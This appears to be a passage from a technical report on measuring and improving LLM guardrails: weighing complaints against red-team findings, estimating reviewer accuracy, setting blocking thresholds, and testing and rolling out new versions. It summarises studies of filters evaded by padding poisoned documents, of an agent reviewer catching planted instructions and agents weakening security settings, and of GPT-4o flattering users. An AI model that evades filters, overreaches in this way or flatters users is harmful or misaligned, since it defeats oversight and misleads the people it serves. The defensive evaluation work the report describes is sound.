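Ranking topics by their total number of complaints, alerts and findings can put a serious problem behind a less serious one. Suppose questions about household chemicals have produced 200 complaints and 300 alerts, while a reproducible jailbreak for nerve agents has produced two alerts and one finding. The totals are 500 and 3, so an operator using this method would start with household chemicals. Giving findings extra weight doesn't solve the problem. A finding would have to count for at least 499 points to put the jailbreak first, and a trivial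 finding would then outrank 498 complaints.

The total also doesn't show whether to loosen or tighten the guardrail. Complaints about blocks are reasons to loosen it and jailbreaks are reasons to tighten it, so a topic with many of both gets a high score. One event can also count three times if a blocked attacker sets off an alert, files a complaint and later appears in a threat report.

A user can explain what a request was for, a random sample of the logs shows how often an error happens, and a security test shows what an attacker could achieve. An operator needs all three kinds of information to judge an error, and having a lot of one doesn't make up for lacking another.

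Pooling works when reviewers can ask the same question about every item. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, Facebook began combining posts that users had reported with posts that its models had flagged, then filtered, ranked and deduplicated them for its moderators, who could ask whether each post broke the rules. A guardrail team could similarly put suspected misses from all three sources in one review queue and complaints about blocks in another.

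For everything else, an operator can keep the evidence side by side. Swanda and colleagues describe a table at Cisco with one entry per prompt. Each entry holds the prompt's labels, the model scores, any matches with known attack patterns, and the source of each piece of information. A reviewer can then see conflicts that a total would hide, such as a prompt that a human labelled harmless but that matches an attack pattern.

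### Combining evidence about one request

Evidence about a single request can be combined numerically, and odds make this easy. Odds of 4 to 1 that a block was wrong mean that four such blocks are wrong for every one that is right. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the request is harmless) / (chance of this evidence if it is harmful)

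Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. In the running example, the guardrail blocks 9,990 harmless requests and 950 harmful ones, so before any report or review, the odds that a blocked request is harmless are 10.5 to 1. Users report 2% of the wrongful blocks and 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that a reviewer clears 90% of the harmless requests and mistakenly clears 5% of the harmful ones.

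| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the request is harmless | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocked it | – | 10.5 to 1 | 91% |
| The user also reported the block | 2% / 5% = 0.4 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| A reviewer then clears the request | 90% / 5% = 18 | 76 to 1 | 99% |
| A reviewer upholds the block instead | 10% / 95% = 0.105 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |

Counting gives the same answer. The reviewer clears about 180 of the 200 justified reports and about 2 of the 47 unjustified ones. The reviewer upholds the block in the other 65 cases, of which 20 are harmless. An operator who banned users whenever one reviewer upheld a block would therefore ban the wrong person in about three in ten such cases.

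In this example, a complaint lowers the odds that a block was mistaken, because people with harmful requests complain two and a half times as often as people with harmless ones. Most complaints are still justified because those odds were so high to begin with. If both groups complained at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and a complaint would leave the odds unchanged. Among vetted security professionals, the ratio might well be above 1. If they reported 5% of wrongful blocks and only 1% of rightful ones, each report would multiply the odds by 5. An operator could estimate separate ratios for reporters with good and bad records, as spam filters do when they weight reporters by reputation.

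The ratio of 0.4 accounts only for the fact that someone complained. The text of the complaint is further evidence, and it can be much stronger. For example, an explanation that fits the earlier messages in the conversation may be common among honest users and rare among attackers.

The same calculation applies to automated red-teaming. *Agentic Security* (2026), which reviews tools for testing systems with language models, describes a test harness that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching scorers detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies, a likelihood ratio of 3. If 5% of attempts succeed, a report raises the odds of a real success from 1:19 to only 3:19, so about six reports in seven are false. A person who confirms 95% of the real successes and 1% of the false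 ones would multiply the odds by another 95, to 15:1.

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the request is harmful. Among harmful requests, the reviewer must be no more likely to make a mistake when the user has complained. This condition can easily fail if the reviewer reads the complaint first. Suppose attackers write such plausible explanations that the reviewer clears 20% of their reported requests instead of 5%. The reviewer's ratio falls from 18 to 4.5, and the odds that a cleared request is harmless are 19 to 1 instead of 76 to 1. The operator would release about nine harmful requests instead of two, while still believing the review was as reliable as before.

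As a precaution, the reviewer can record one verdict before reading the complaint and another afterwards. The operator can then measure how often complaints change verdicts and have a second person check the cases where they do.

When a classifier multiplies evidence that isn't independent, its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but it tends to rank cases in the right order (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). An operator can therefore use combined odds to decide which reports to review first, but should check a sample of real cases before treating 76 to 1 as the actual odds.

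### Measuring reviewers without an answer key

The example took the reviewer's rates of 90% and 5% as given, but a real operator has to estimate them, usually without knowing which requests were harmful. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for this problem in medicine, where several observers record a patient's condition and nobody knows the true answer.

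For guardrails, the method starts by treating the majority verdict on each request as correct. It then calculates how often each labeller disagrees with those verdicts, separately for harmful and harmless requests. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each request is harmful, giving more weight to accurate labellers. It repeats the two calculations until the results barely change.

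A simplified case with three labellers shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that each labeller is equally accurate on harmful and harmless requests and that their mistakes are independent. Let m be twice the rate at which two labellers agree, minus 1. Then:

accuracy of A = (1 + √(m_AB × m_AC / m_BC)) / 2

In the table, A is a human reviewer, and B and C are language models.

| | A and B agree | A and C agree | B and C agree | True accuracy of A, B, C | Estimated accuracy |
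|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 86% | 77% | 74% | 95%, 90%, 80% | 95%, 90%, 80% |
| B and C make the same mistakes | 77% | 77% | 100% | 95%, 80%, 80% | 77%, 100%, 100% |

When the mistakes are independent, the formula recovers all three accuracies from the agreement rates alone. It also assumes that the labellers do better than guessing, since three labellers who were usually wrong could produce the same rates. When the two models share their mistakes, the formula makes both appear perfect and makes the human, who is the most accurate of the three, appear to be the worst. An operator who believed these estimates would side with the models whenever they disagreed with the human, although the human would be right in 19 of every 23 such cases.

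Language models do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation φ between the models' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

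The panel's nine models had a correlation of φ = 0.391, which made their votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

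The figures may differ for guardrail labels, because these were general language questions, some of which people disagree about, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o. The causes of the problem are still likely to apply. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists shared training text, similar architectures, reused prompts and common failures in refusing requests as causes.

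Large platforms have used methods related to Dawid–Skene with human moderators. Facebook (2020) describes CLARA, a system that estimates each reviewer's error rates and treats a classifier's score as the vote of an "artificial reviewer". CLARA requests another review only when confidence in a decision is too low. In one deployment, it needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. Facebook also noticed that reviewers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which is another form of shared error.

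*Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which describes work at Meta, lets the estimate of each reviewer's accuracy vary with the classifier's score. A reviewer may be nearly perfect on blatant violations but little better than guessing on borderline posts. A single accuracy figure would therefore make the borderline verdicts look more reliable than they are. The change improved predictions of the true labels on public datasets by 1–4%.

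Random samples contain too few harmful requests to show how often a reviewer misses them, so Meta sends reviewers a larger share of likely violations. A guardrail team could also mix in requests with known answers, such as reproduced jailbreaks and expert-checked harmless prompts. This would reveal when two models make the same mistakes, because both would fail on the same requests.

User complaints don't fit the method well, because a reviewer gives a verdict on every request they see, while a user who doesn't complain may not have agreed with the block.

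### Estimating the faults that nobody has found

An operator may also want to know how many faults remain undiscovered. A fault here is a cause of errors, such as a classifier treating any mention of explosives as dangerous, and one fault can affect thousands of requests. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch.

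Suppose that users find 60 faults and testers find 40, and that 12 faults are on both lists. The testers found 12 of the users' 60 faults, or 20%. If those 60 are typical, the testers found about 20% of all faults, so their 40 faults imply a total of 200. In general:

estimated total = (faults found by users × faults found by testers) / faults found by both

Together, the two groups have found 88 different faults (60 + 40 − 12), which leaves an estimated 112 undiscovered. For small numbers, a correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which lowers the estimated total from 200 faults to 191.

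*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested six versions of capture-recapture in simulations of two people inspecting software. Chapman's version was the best for deciding whether to inspect again, but when the two inspectors were unlikely to find the same defects, its typical estimate could be more than 90% too low.

The method fails in a different way when the two groups look for different errors, as users and testers usually do. Suppose a guardrail has 150 faults, of which 100 block harmless requests and 50 let harmful ones through. Users find 60 of the faults that block harmless requests and none of the others. Testers find 35 faults that let harmful requests through and 5 that block harmless ones, and users also found 3 of those 5. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 3 = 800 faults, more than five times the true number. The overlap is small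 because the groups searched in different places, but a small overlap raises the formula's estimate whatever its cause.

Estimating the two kinds of fault separately gives the correct total for wrongful blocks, 60 × 5 / 3 = 100. The formula gives no estimate for misses, because users found none. Comparing the testers' findings with those of a second team would work better than comparing them with user reports, provided the two teams worked separately.

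Even when both groups look for the same kind of fault, they may find only the obvious ones. If 50 faults are obvious and 150 are obscure, each group might find 40 of the obvious faults, with 32 found by both. The estimate would then be 50, and no one could tell from the data that another 150 exist.

Passing reports between teams also distorts the estimate. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture*, studied this problem in public health, where the police may refer a drug user to a treatment service. The person then appears on both lists only because of the referral. Suppose that support staff forward 20 of the users' 60 faults to the testers, who already have 4 of them. The testers' list grows from 40 to 56 and the overlap from 12 to 28, so the estimate falls from 200 to 120 even though the actual number of faults has not changed. To avoid this, testers should record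 which faults they found themselves and count only those as theirs in the calculation.

A third source doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, recommends at least three sources so analysts can check whether two of them depend on each other. But when Jones and colleagues applied the method to three lists of drug users in England, four models that fitted the data equally well gave estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000.

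Deciding whether two faults are the same is also hard. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it often isn't obvious whether two program crashes come from the same vulnerability. Jailbreak prompts present the same difficulty. If engineers decided that only 6 of the 12 shared faults were the same, the estimate would double to 400. The guardrail must also stay the same while both groups search, since an update can remove old faults and add new ones. An operator can use the method to compare similar searches of one version, but should not publish the result as a count of remaining faults.

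### When is a block worth its cost?

Even with good evidence about a request, an operator has to decide how sure to be before blocking it. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking causes harm only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing it causes harm only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

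(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the rule:

block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is a 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, probability of harm. The guardrail should then block a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan, whose paper derives the rule, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

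The rule applies to each additional request the guardrail might block, not to the average. In the running example, lowering the threshold blocked 666 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught. That isn't worthwhile if missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, although the guardrail's existing blocks, at 10.5 harmless requests per harmful one, are easily justified.

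Costs can be measured in units other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. But they must all be measured from the same baseline. If an operator counts a helpful answer as a gain of 1 and refusing to give it as a loss of 1, it counts the value of that answer twice, which would raise the threshold from 1% to about 2%.

A classifier's score is often a poor estimate of p. If half of a classifier's training examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 may mean that the odds of harm are 9 to 1 in that mixture. In live traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the odds fall to 9 to 999 and the probability of harm is about 0.9%. With a cost ratio of 99, the guardrail should let this request through despite its score.

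Attackers can also change how a filter's scores relate to the probability of harm. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters that look for poisoned documents before a language model reads them. They padded the poisoned documents with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. Their own filter still ranked a poisoned document above a clean one about 95% of the time, but at its working threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of clean documents, it missed 32.1%. The cost ratio had not changed, but the threshold no longer matched the probability of harm. An operator therefore has to recheck the link between scores and harm whenever attacks change.

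Developers who set a threshold also choose how many wrongful blocks they will accept to prevent one miss, even if they never discuss it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, picks the threshold that maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless items allowed. This gives a one-percentage-point gain in recall the same weight as a one-percentage-point drop in false positives. In the running example, one point of recall is 10 harmful requests and one point of false positives is 9,990 harmless ones, so one miss counts as much as 999 wrongful blocks. That ratio may be reasonable for weapons, but probably not for mild profanity.

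Who should choose the ratio is a governance question. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a configurable guardrail and leaves the threshold to the business that deploys it. The business knows its users, but it mostly sees its own costs. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that false positives can seriously degrade the user experience and increase maintenance costs. People harmed by an attack are often not customers, so their losses may never appear in the company's figures. A security team has the opposite bias, because its members are blamed for misses and seldom hear from a student who gave up after being wrongly blocked.

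A named policy owner should therefore consult both product and security staff, then set the ratio for each category of harm in writing. For the most severe harms, a regulator may reasonably want a say, since most of the people at risk have no relationship with the company. Nobody can estimate such a ratio precisely, but a range is often enough. If the estimates run from 20 to 500, the blocking threshold lies between 0.2% and 4.8%. A request with a 10% chance of harm should be blocked at either end, so the parties need to debate only requests whose chance of harm falls between those two thresholds.

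The threshold also depends on the action. If falling back to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal and prevents the harm equally well, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.1%. The operator can then intervene on far more requests for the same total inconvenience to harmless users.

### From a pile of reports to a decision

The first step is to merge duplicates. Staff can match reports and log entries by request ID, then group the remaining cases by likely cause. They should keep each original report so that they can still count how many people an error affected.

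Next, someone reruns the request on the current version of the guardrail to confirm the error and looks for the cause. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost*, by Mola, Guo and Potts, gives an example from the software company Datadog, whose guardrail had flagged a request for help with mathematics. The detailed record showed that the classifier had mistaken a block of Python code in the model's explanation for an attempt to inject code. Engineers adjusted the classifier's weighting, which fixed the error without reducing recall.

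The team then estimates how often the error occurs. For wrongful blocks, reviewers read a random sample of similar blocks, and for misses they read a weighted sample of the requests that passed.

The security team rates severity using agreed criteria, such as how much an attacker gains beyond what existing tools offer. It should also rate wrongful blocks that hinder defensive work, since a hospital that can't get help fixing a flaw is at risk too.

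Engineers use these answers to choose the narrowest change that solves the problem. A new rule for verified testers affects fewer people than a retrained classifier, which can in turn be more selective than a lower threshold. Swanda and colleagues use pattern-matching rules for urgent false positives as well as new attacks, because a rule's effect on other traffic is easier to predict than a new model's. But a pattern that stops one wording of an attack is too narrow if a slight rewording gets through.

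When the sources conflict, the right person to decide depends on what the disagreement is about.

| Disagreement | What can settle it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Was this request harmless? | The full conversation, the user's explanation and a second reviewer | The head of the review team |
| How often does the error happen? | A random sample from the logs | The team that runs the logs |
| What could an attacker do? | A reproduced test and a comparison with other tools | The security team |
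| How many wrongful blocks is one prevented harm worth? | A judgement about costs | The policy owner |

The security team also needs the power to impose an emergency block without waiting for the policy owner, provided the block has an expiry date.

Suppose a guardrail blocks most requests to explain crash reports, the records a program leaves when it fails. In one week, 120 programmers complain that they were only debugging their own software. The security team objects to loosening the guardrail at all, because with it off, its testers used crash reports from other people's software to get working exploits in 8 of 10 attempts. The logs show 6,000 of these blocks a week.

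Reviewers confirm that most of the complaints are justified, and engineers reproduce the testers' technique, so both sides have good evidence. The team reads a random sample of 600 blocked requests and finds that most of the harmful ones ask how to control what the program does after it crashes.

| Type of request | Blocks in the sample | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how to control the program after the crash | 60 | 11 | 18% |
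| Other questions about crash reports | 540 | 1 | 0.19% |
| All | 600 | 12 | 2% |

With a cost ratio of 99, the threshold is 1%. The operator should therefore keep blocking these requests if the only alternative is to allow them all, even though the programmers are right that 98% of the blocks are wrong. Judging by the sample, it would be better to block only requests about controlling the program. Blocks would fall from 6,000 to about 600 a week. The guardrail would stop blocking about 5,390 harmless requests and start missing about 10 harmful ones, a ratio of 539 to 1.

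One harmful request in 540 is little evidence, but the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.9%, which is under the threshold. The security team may object that an exploit can do far more harm than the 99 wrongful blocks assumed in the ratio. If a miss does more harm than 539 wrongful blocks, the broad block should stay. More complaints or jailbreaks would not settle how the two harms compare, so the policy owner decides.

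The policy owner asks the security team whether attackers could get the same exploits elsewhere. The testers find that a free model produces them in 7 of 10 attempts, so the owner keeps the ratio at 99 and approves the narrower block. Attackers may learn to avoid asking directly about control, and the narrower block would then let their harmful requests through. The owner therefore has the testers try reworded versions before release and has reviewers sample the newly allowed requests every week. The owner also orders the broad block restored if more than 1% of those requests prove harmful.

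## How can a team tell whether a change improved the guardrail?

Suppose the operator in the running example receives 250 complaints about blocks one week, retrains its guardrail, and receives 200 the next week. The retraining may have helped. But if complaints normally vary between 150 and 250 a week, a team that makes changes only after the worst weeks will usually see complaints fall even when the changes do nothing. Users may also have stopped reporting blocks. If the guardrail still blocks 9,990 harmless requests but users report only 1% of those blocks instead of 2%, justified complaints halve even though the guardrail hasn't improved.

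A drop in alerts is just as ambiguous, because a guardrail that misses more attacks also raises fewer alerts. For the same reason, the drop in Claude Fable's blocks didn't show whether more attacks were getting through. If a known jailbreak disappears from the logs after a fix, attackers may have stopped using it or switched to one the guardrail might not recognise, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher.

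Engineers need to test the changed guardrail on requests that played no part in the change. The complaints that led to the change are a poor test, because a classifier trained on 200 corrected complaints should get most of those 200 right even if it hasn't improved on anything else.

### Tests that played no part in the fix

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber tests changes to the guardrail on its customer-facing agents. A language model reads a list of what each agent is for, then allows or blocks each request and answer. The guardrail can block off-topic requests, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice, as well as attacks. Engineers usually correct mistakes by editing the list, without retraining the model.

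Before editing the guardrail, the team divides its examples into one pool for finding problems and a held-out pool for checking the result. It puts near-copies and variants from one attack campaign in the same pool. Otherwise, it might use 30 rewordings of a jailbreak to guide the edit and 10 more to test it, and a guardrail that had learned only that jailbreak would pass.

The held-out examples form three sets: clear cases that every version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. Uber sets the pass marks in advance, and a new version must meet them on all three sets. A version that does better against attacks still fails if it falls below the pass mark on ordinary requests.

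Once engineers have fixed an error, they can keep the request that triggered it in the first set as a regression test, which shows whether an old fault has come back. They should also keep the harmless counterpart of each old jailbreak. A fixed pass mark prevents the slow decline that Sangfor's release rule permits. However, a team learns little about new errors from regression tests, since engineers have usually seen the cases many times.

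Harmless and harmful test cases may have to come from different places. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) tests a reviewer model that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent Codex may take actions outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. The harmless cases were real actions that OpenAI staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure what share the reviewer would stop, so the harmful cases were synthetic. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of cases with planted instructions to run malicious code or leak data.

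These figures depend on which cases the team counted. Adding attacks that delete or tamper with data lowers the 99.3% to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues judged many of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. The reviewer refused 0.9% of approved actions, but some of those refusals may have been correct, because staff sometimes approve actions without understanding them.

Swanda and colleagues describe a similar process at Cisco. When analysts write a new text-matching rule, the system scans every prompt in the company's database with the old and new rules, and staff inspect the prompts whose result has changed. The scan is quick and takes little compute because the classifiers haven't changed and the system can reuse their stored scores. Releasing a new classifier takes from several days to several weeks, and the threat intelligence team and the classifier's owners review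 the differences before it reaches customers. The paper shows how a careful release works, but it includes no error rates, so readers can't judge how well this one performs.

Cisco's team also insists on very accurate labels for harmless prompts. Suppose 0.5% of the "harmless" test prompts are really harmful. A guardrail that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.8% of the rest will appear to have a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. A later version that catches more of the mislabelled prompts will look worse, although it is better.

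### How many harmless requests are enough?

Suppose a team hopes that a change has cut the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. In the running example, that would spare about 2,000 people a wrongful block. To check, the team gives one group of harmless requests to the old version and another to the new. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (the power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates:

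requests in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 35,000 harmless requests in each group. The old version would wrongly block about 350 of them and the new one about 280, a gap of 70. Chance alone typically moves that gap by about 25 in either direction, so a gap of 70 would usually be distinguishable from chance.

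| Fall in the false-positive rate | Harmless requests needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| From 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| From 1.0% to 0.9% | 148,000 |

The groups are large, but reviewers can skip most of the requests because every false positive is among the blocked ones and almost all live traffic is harmless. At the running example's base rate, the two groups would contain about 700 blocks in total, including correct ones. Two reviewers could each read all of them in a few days.

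### What a test with no misses proves

Misses need a different calculation, because a good guardrail may stop every attack in a test. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none gets through. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

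The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a miss.

The attempts must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial than to 300, since the guardrail will probably stop nearly all of them or nearly none. The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the testers wrote all 300 in English, the result provides almost no information about attacks in Base64.

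### What benchmarks of over-blocking leave out

Public benchmarks are a quick way to compare guardrails, but error rates on them seldom match those in live traffic. XSTest and the legal questions in *COGNIT-Guard*, for example, contain many alarming words, so a classifier that wrongly flags 36% of the legal questions won't block 36% of ordinary users.

Pal and colleagues built a broader benchmark called PAGE, with 2,180 messages for four kinds of agent: office, Slack, banking and travel assistants. It contains harmless messages, attacks, off-topic messages and mixtures. They tested the same language model with different written instructions. The table leaves out the mixtures, so about half of the messages it covers should be blocked.

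| Instructions given to the guardrail | Harmless messages blocked | Other messages wrongly allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 3.7% | 25.0% | 85.7% |
| A list of what is permitted | 3.7% | 9.9% | 93.2% |
| The same list after one revision | 3.6% | 4.7% | 95.9% |
| Lists of what is permitted and what is prohibited | 8.2% | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| A list of what is prohibited | 8.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

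Off-topic messages account for most of the differences. With only a list of prohibited requests, the guardrail still caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of off-topic messages, because nobody can list every topic outside an agent's purpose.

In the accuracy column, the revised list looks only slightly better than the two lists together. With the running example's mix of traffic, the gap would be much wider. Adding the list of prohibited requests would catch about 27 more of the 1,000 harmful requests but block about 46,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,700 for each additional harmful request caught. The ratio would be less extreme for an agent that also has to turn away off-topic requests, because it would have more requests to catch.

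The team revised the list by studying the guardrail's errors on PAGE, so part of the rise from 93.2% to 95.9% may come from fitting the list to the benchmark. Pal and colleagues also report checking this gain on held-out messages.

One labelling decision can affect the measured results more than any of the changes to the list. PAGE includes 180 messages that combine a permitted request with a prohibited one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send someone's data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. Its false-positive rate is 3.6% if blocking these messages is correct, but 17.1% if they should be let through because part of each is legitimate. The guardrail's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a team should settle such labelling questions before it compares two versions.

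PAGE is also too small to detect modest improvements. It has 1,004 harmless messages, so a fall in the rate of wrongful blocks from 1.0% to 0.8% would mean about 8 blocks instead of 10. Some messages in the collection are repeats, which reduces the information further.

A language model wrote 836 of the harmless messages, and they probably lack many of the misspellings, pasted files and half-finished thoughts that real people send. The longest message in the whole set is 152 words. In production, 2.1% of prompts exceed the guardrail's length limit and are rejected before they reach the model. If an application treats those rejections as blocks, they could affect more people than the classifier's mistakes do, and a benchmark of short messages would not measure that effect.

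Pal and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. Both are lower than on PAGE, probably because ordinary traffic contains fewer difficult cases. In another test on one of Uber's own agents, the same model approved 99–100% of harmless requests but also 15% of generic attacks. The instructions may have differed between the tests, but the same model had miss rates of 15%, 4.7% and under 2%, so a single figure means little without a description of the test.

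### Running the new version in shadow mode

Uber next runs the new version on a sample of live requests in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect. Cisco normally keeps a shadow version running beside the production one. When Cisco can't use customers' actual prompts, it compares flag rates on synthetic or previously collected prompts. This protects privacy better but has some of the weaknesses of a benchmark.

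Because both versions judge the same requests, shadow mode needs much less data than a comparison of separate groups. Suppose that the old version wrongly blocks 1.0% of harmless requests and the new one 0.8%, and that 0.7% are requests both block. Only the old version is wrong on 0.3%, and only the new one on 0.1%. The errors they share can't affect the comparison, so the team can ignore them. The number of requests needed is roughly:

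requests = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.003 + 0.001) / (0.003 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,800

Testing both versions on the same requests takes 7,800 harmless requests, compared with 70,000 for two separate groups. The two versions would disagree on about 31 of the 7,800, and the new version would be right on about 23 of those. The advantage of using the same requests shrinks as the two versions' errors overlap less.

Pal and colleagues warn that disagreements between two versions of a guardrail show where to look but are not an error rate. If a new version allows 3,000 requests that the old one blocked, it may have corrected 3,000 mistakes or let through hundreds of attacks, so someone still has to decide which version was right.

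To label live examples, Uber has a stronger language model judge each one without seeing the guardrail's decision. Staff then independently review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of the cases where they agree. The sample is needed to find errors the two models share. Suppose the judge disagrees with the guardrail on 200 of 10,000 decisions, and reviewers find that the guardrail was wrong in 80 of them. If they also review one in 20 of the 9,800 agreements and find two errors, they can estimate that all the agreements contain about 40, for a total of about 120. Without the sample, the team would report only 80.

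Shadow mode can't show how people respond to a block, because nobody sees the new version's blocks. It also can't fully test an output check. When the old version stops a request, the model produces no answer for the new version to check, so the team may not find errors on newly permitted conversations until release.

### Releasing to a small share of users

After shadow mode, Uber lets the new version make real decisions for a limited share of traffic, and Cisco moves customers over gradually. At Uber, someone who didn't make the change has to approve each release. The version that goes live must also be the one that passed the tests. Uber freezes a copy of the lists for each release so later edits can't affect it, and Cisco never alters a deployed version.

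An operator should assign the new version by account rather than by request. Otherwise a user might see the same question blocked and then answered, and an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker version.

Assigning accounts makes the sample less informative, because one person's requests resemble one another. A programmer whose first question triggers a false positive will probably trigger more. If each account sends m requests and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the team needs more data by a factor of:

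1 + (m − 1) × r

With 10 requests per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the sample grows from 35,000 requests to 66,500. If the guardrail handles a million requests a day and 1% go to the new version, collecting that sample takes almost a week instead of three and a half days.

The team also has to decide in advance when to stop testing. If it checks the results ten times during the test and declares success the first time the difference looks significant, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 19%.

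With a release of this size, the team can quickly detect sudden over-blocking. The new version would normally block about 18 requests in four hours, so 36 would be a clear warning. But the team would learn almost nothing about misses, because in the running example only one harmful request would get through every two days, and probably nobody would notice it. To find misses, the team has to rely on red-teaming and on reviews of what the guardrail allowed.

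### When users are happy and experts are not

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a team can misjudge a small release. The update changed the model rather than a filter, but its review process was much like that of a guardrail release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

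OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company put the good results ahead of the testers' vague concern and launched the update.

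The good figures were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a new training signal, and its A/B tests also use those votes to judge models. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the test, whether or not it gave good advice. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its later account, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. A team therefore also needs to test the exact combination of changes it plans to release.

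A guardrail team could make the same mistake by loosening a filter because users complain and then measuring success by user satisfaction. Users, including those who want help with an attack, would almost certainly prefer the looser filter.

When one tester is uneasy about a change, the team can run another test rather than automatically stop the release. Experts can dislike a change just because it is unfamiliar, and people remember the warnings that turned out to be right more readily than the false alarms. The tester could collect the conversations that bothered them, and other reviewers could compare the old and new answers without knowing which version wrote each. If the reviewers share the concern, the team has a specific problem to measure. OpenAI went further and committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for flattery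 to its release process.

### Going back to the old version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

A team can restore a guardrail's old version faster if that version is still available. Cisco keeps earlier versions ready in every environment. Uber distributes each agent's lists as settings, separately from the software that runs the model, so it can restore the old lists without reinstalling anything.

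Restoring an old guardrail also restores its weaknesses. If the new version stopped a serious jailbreak but blocks too much ordinary debugging, rolling back makes the jailbreak work again, possibly after attackers have learned about it. The team should therefore prepare a narrow temporary rule against that jailbreak before releasing the new version, as Cisco's analysts can do with text-matching rules.

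The team should also write down beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who can order it. A doubling of blocks is a sensible trigger for over-blocking. Misses are too rare to count this way, so one reproduced attack should be enough if it causes severe harm and the old version would have stopped it.
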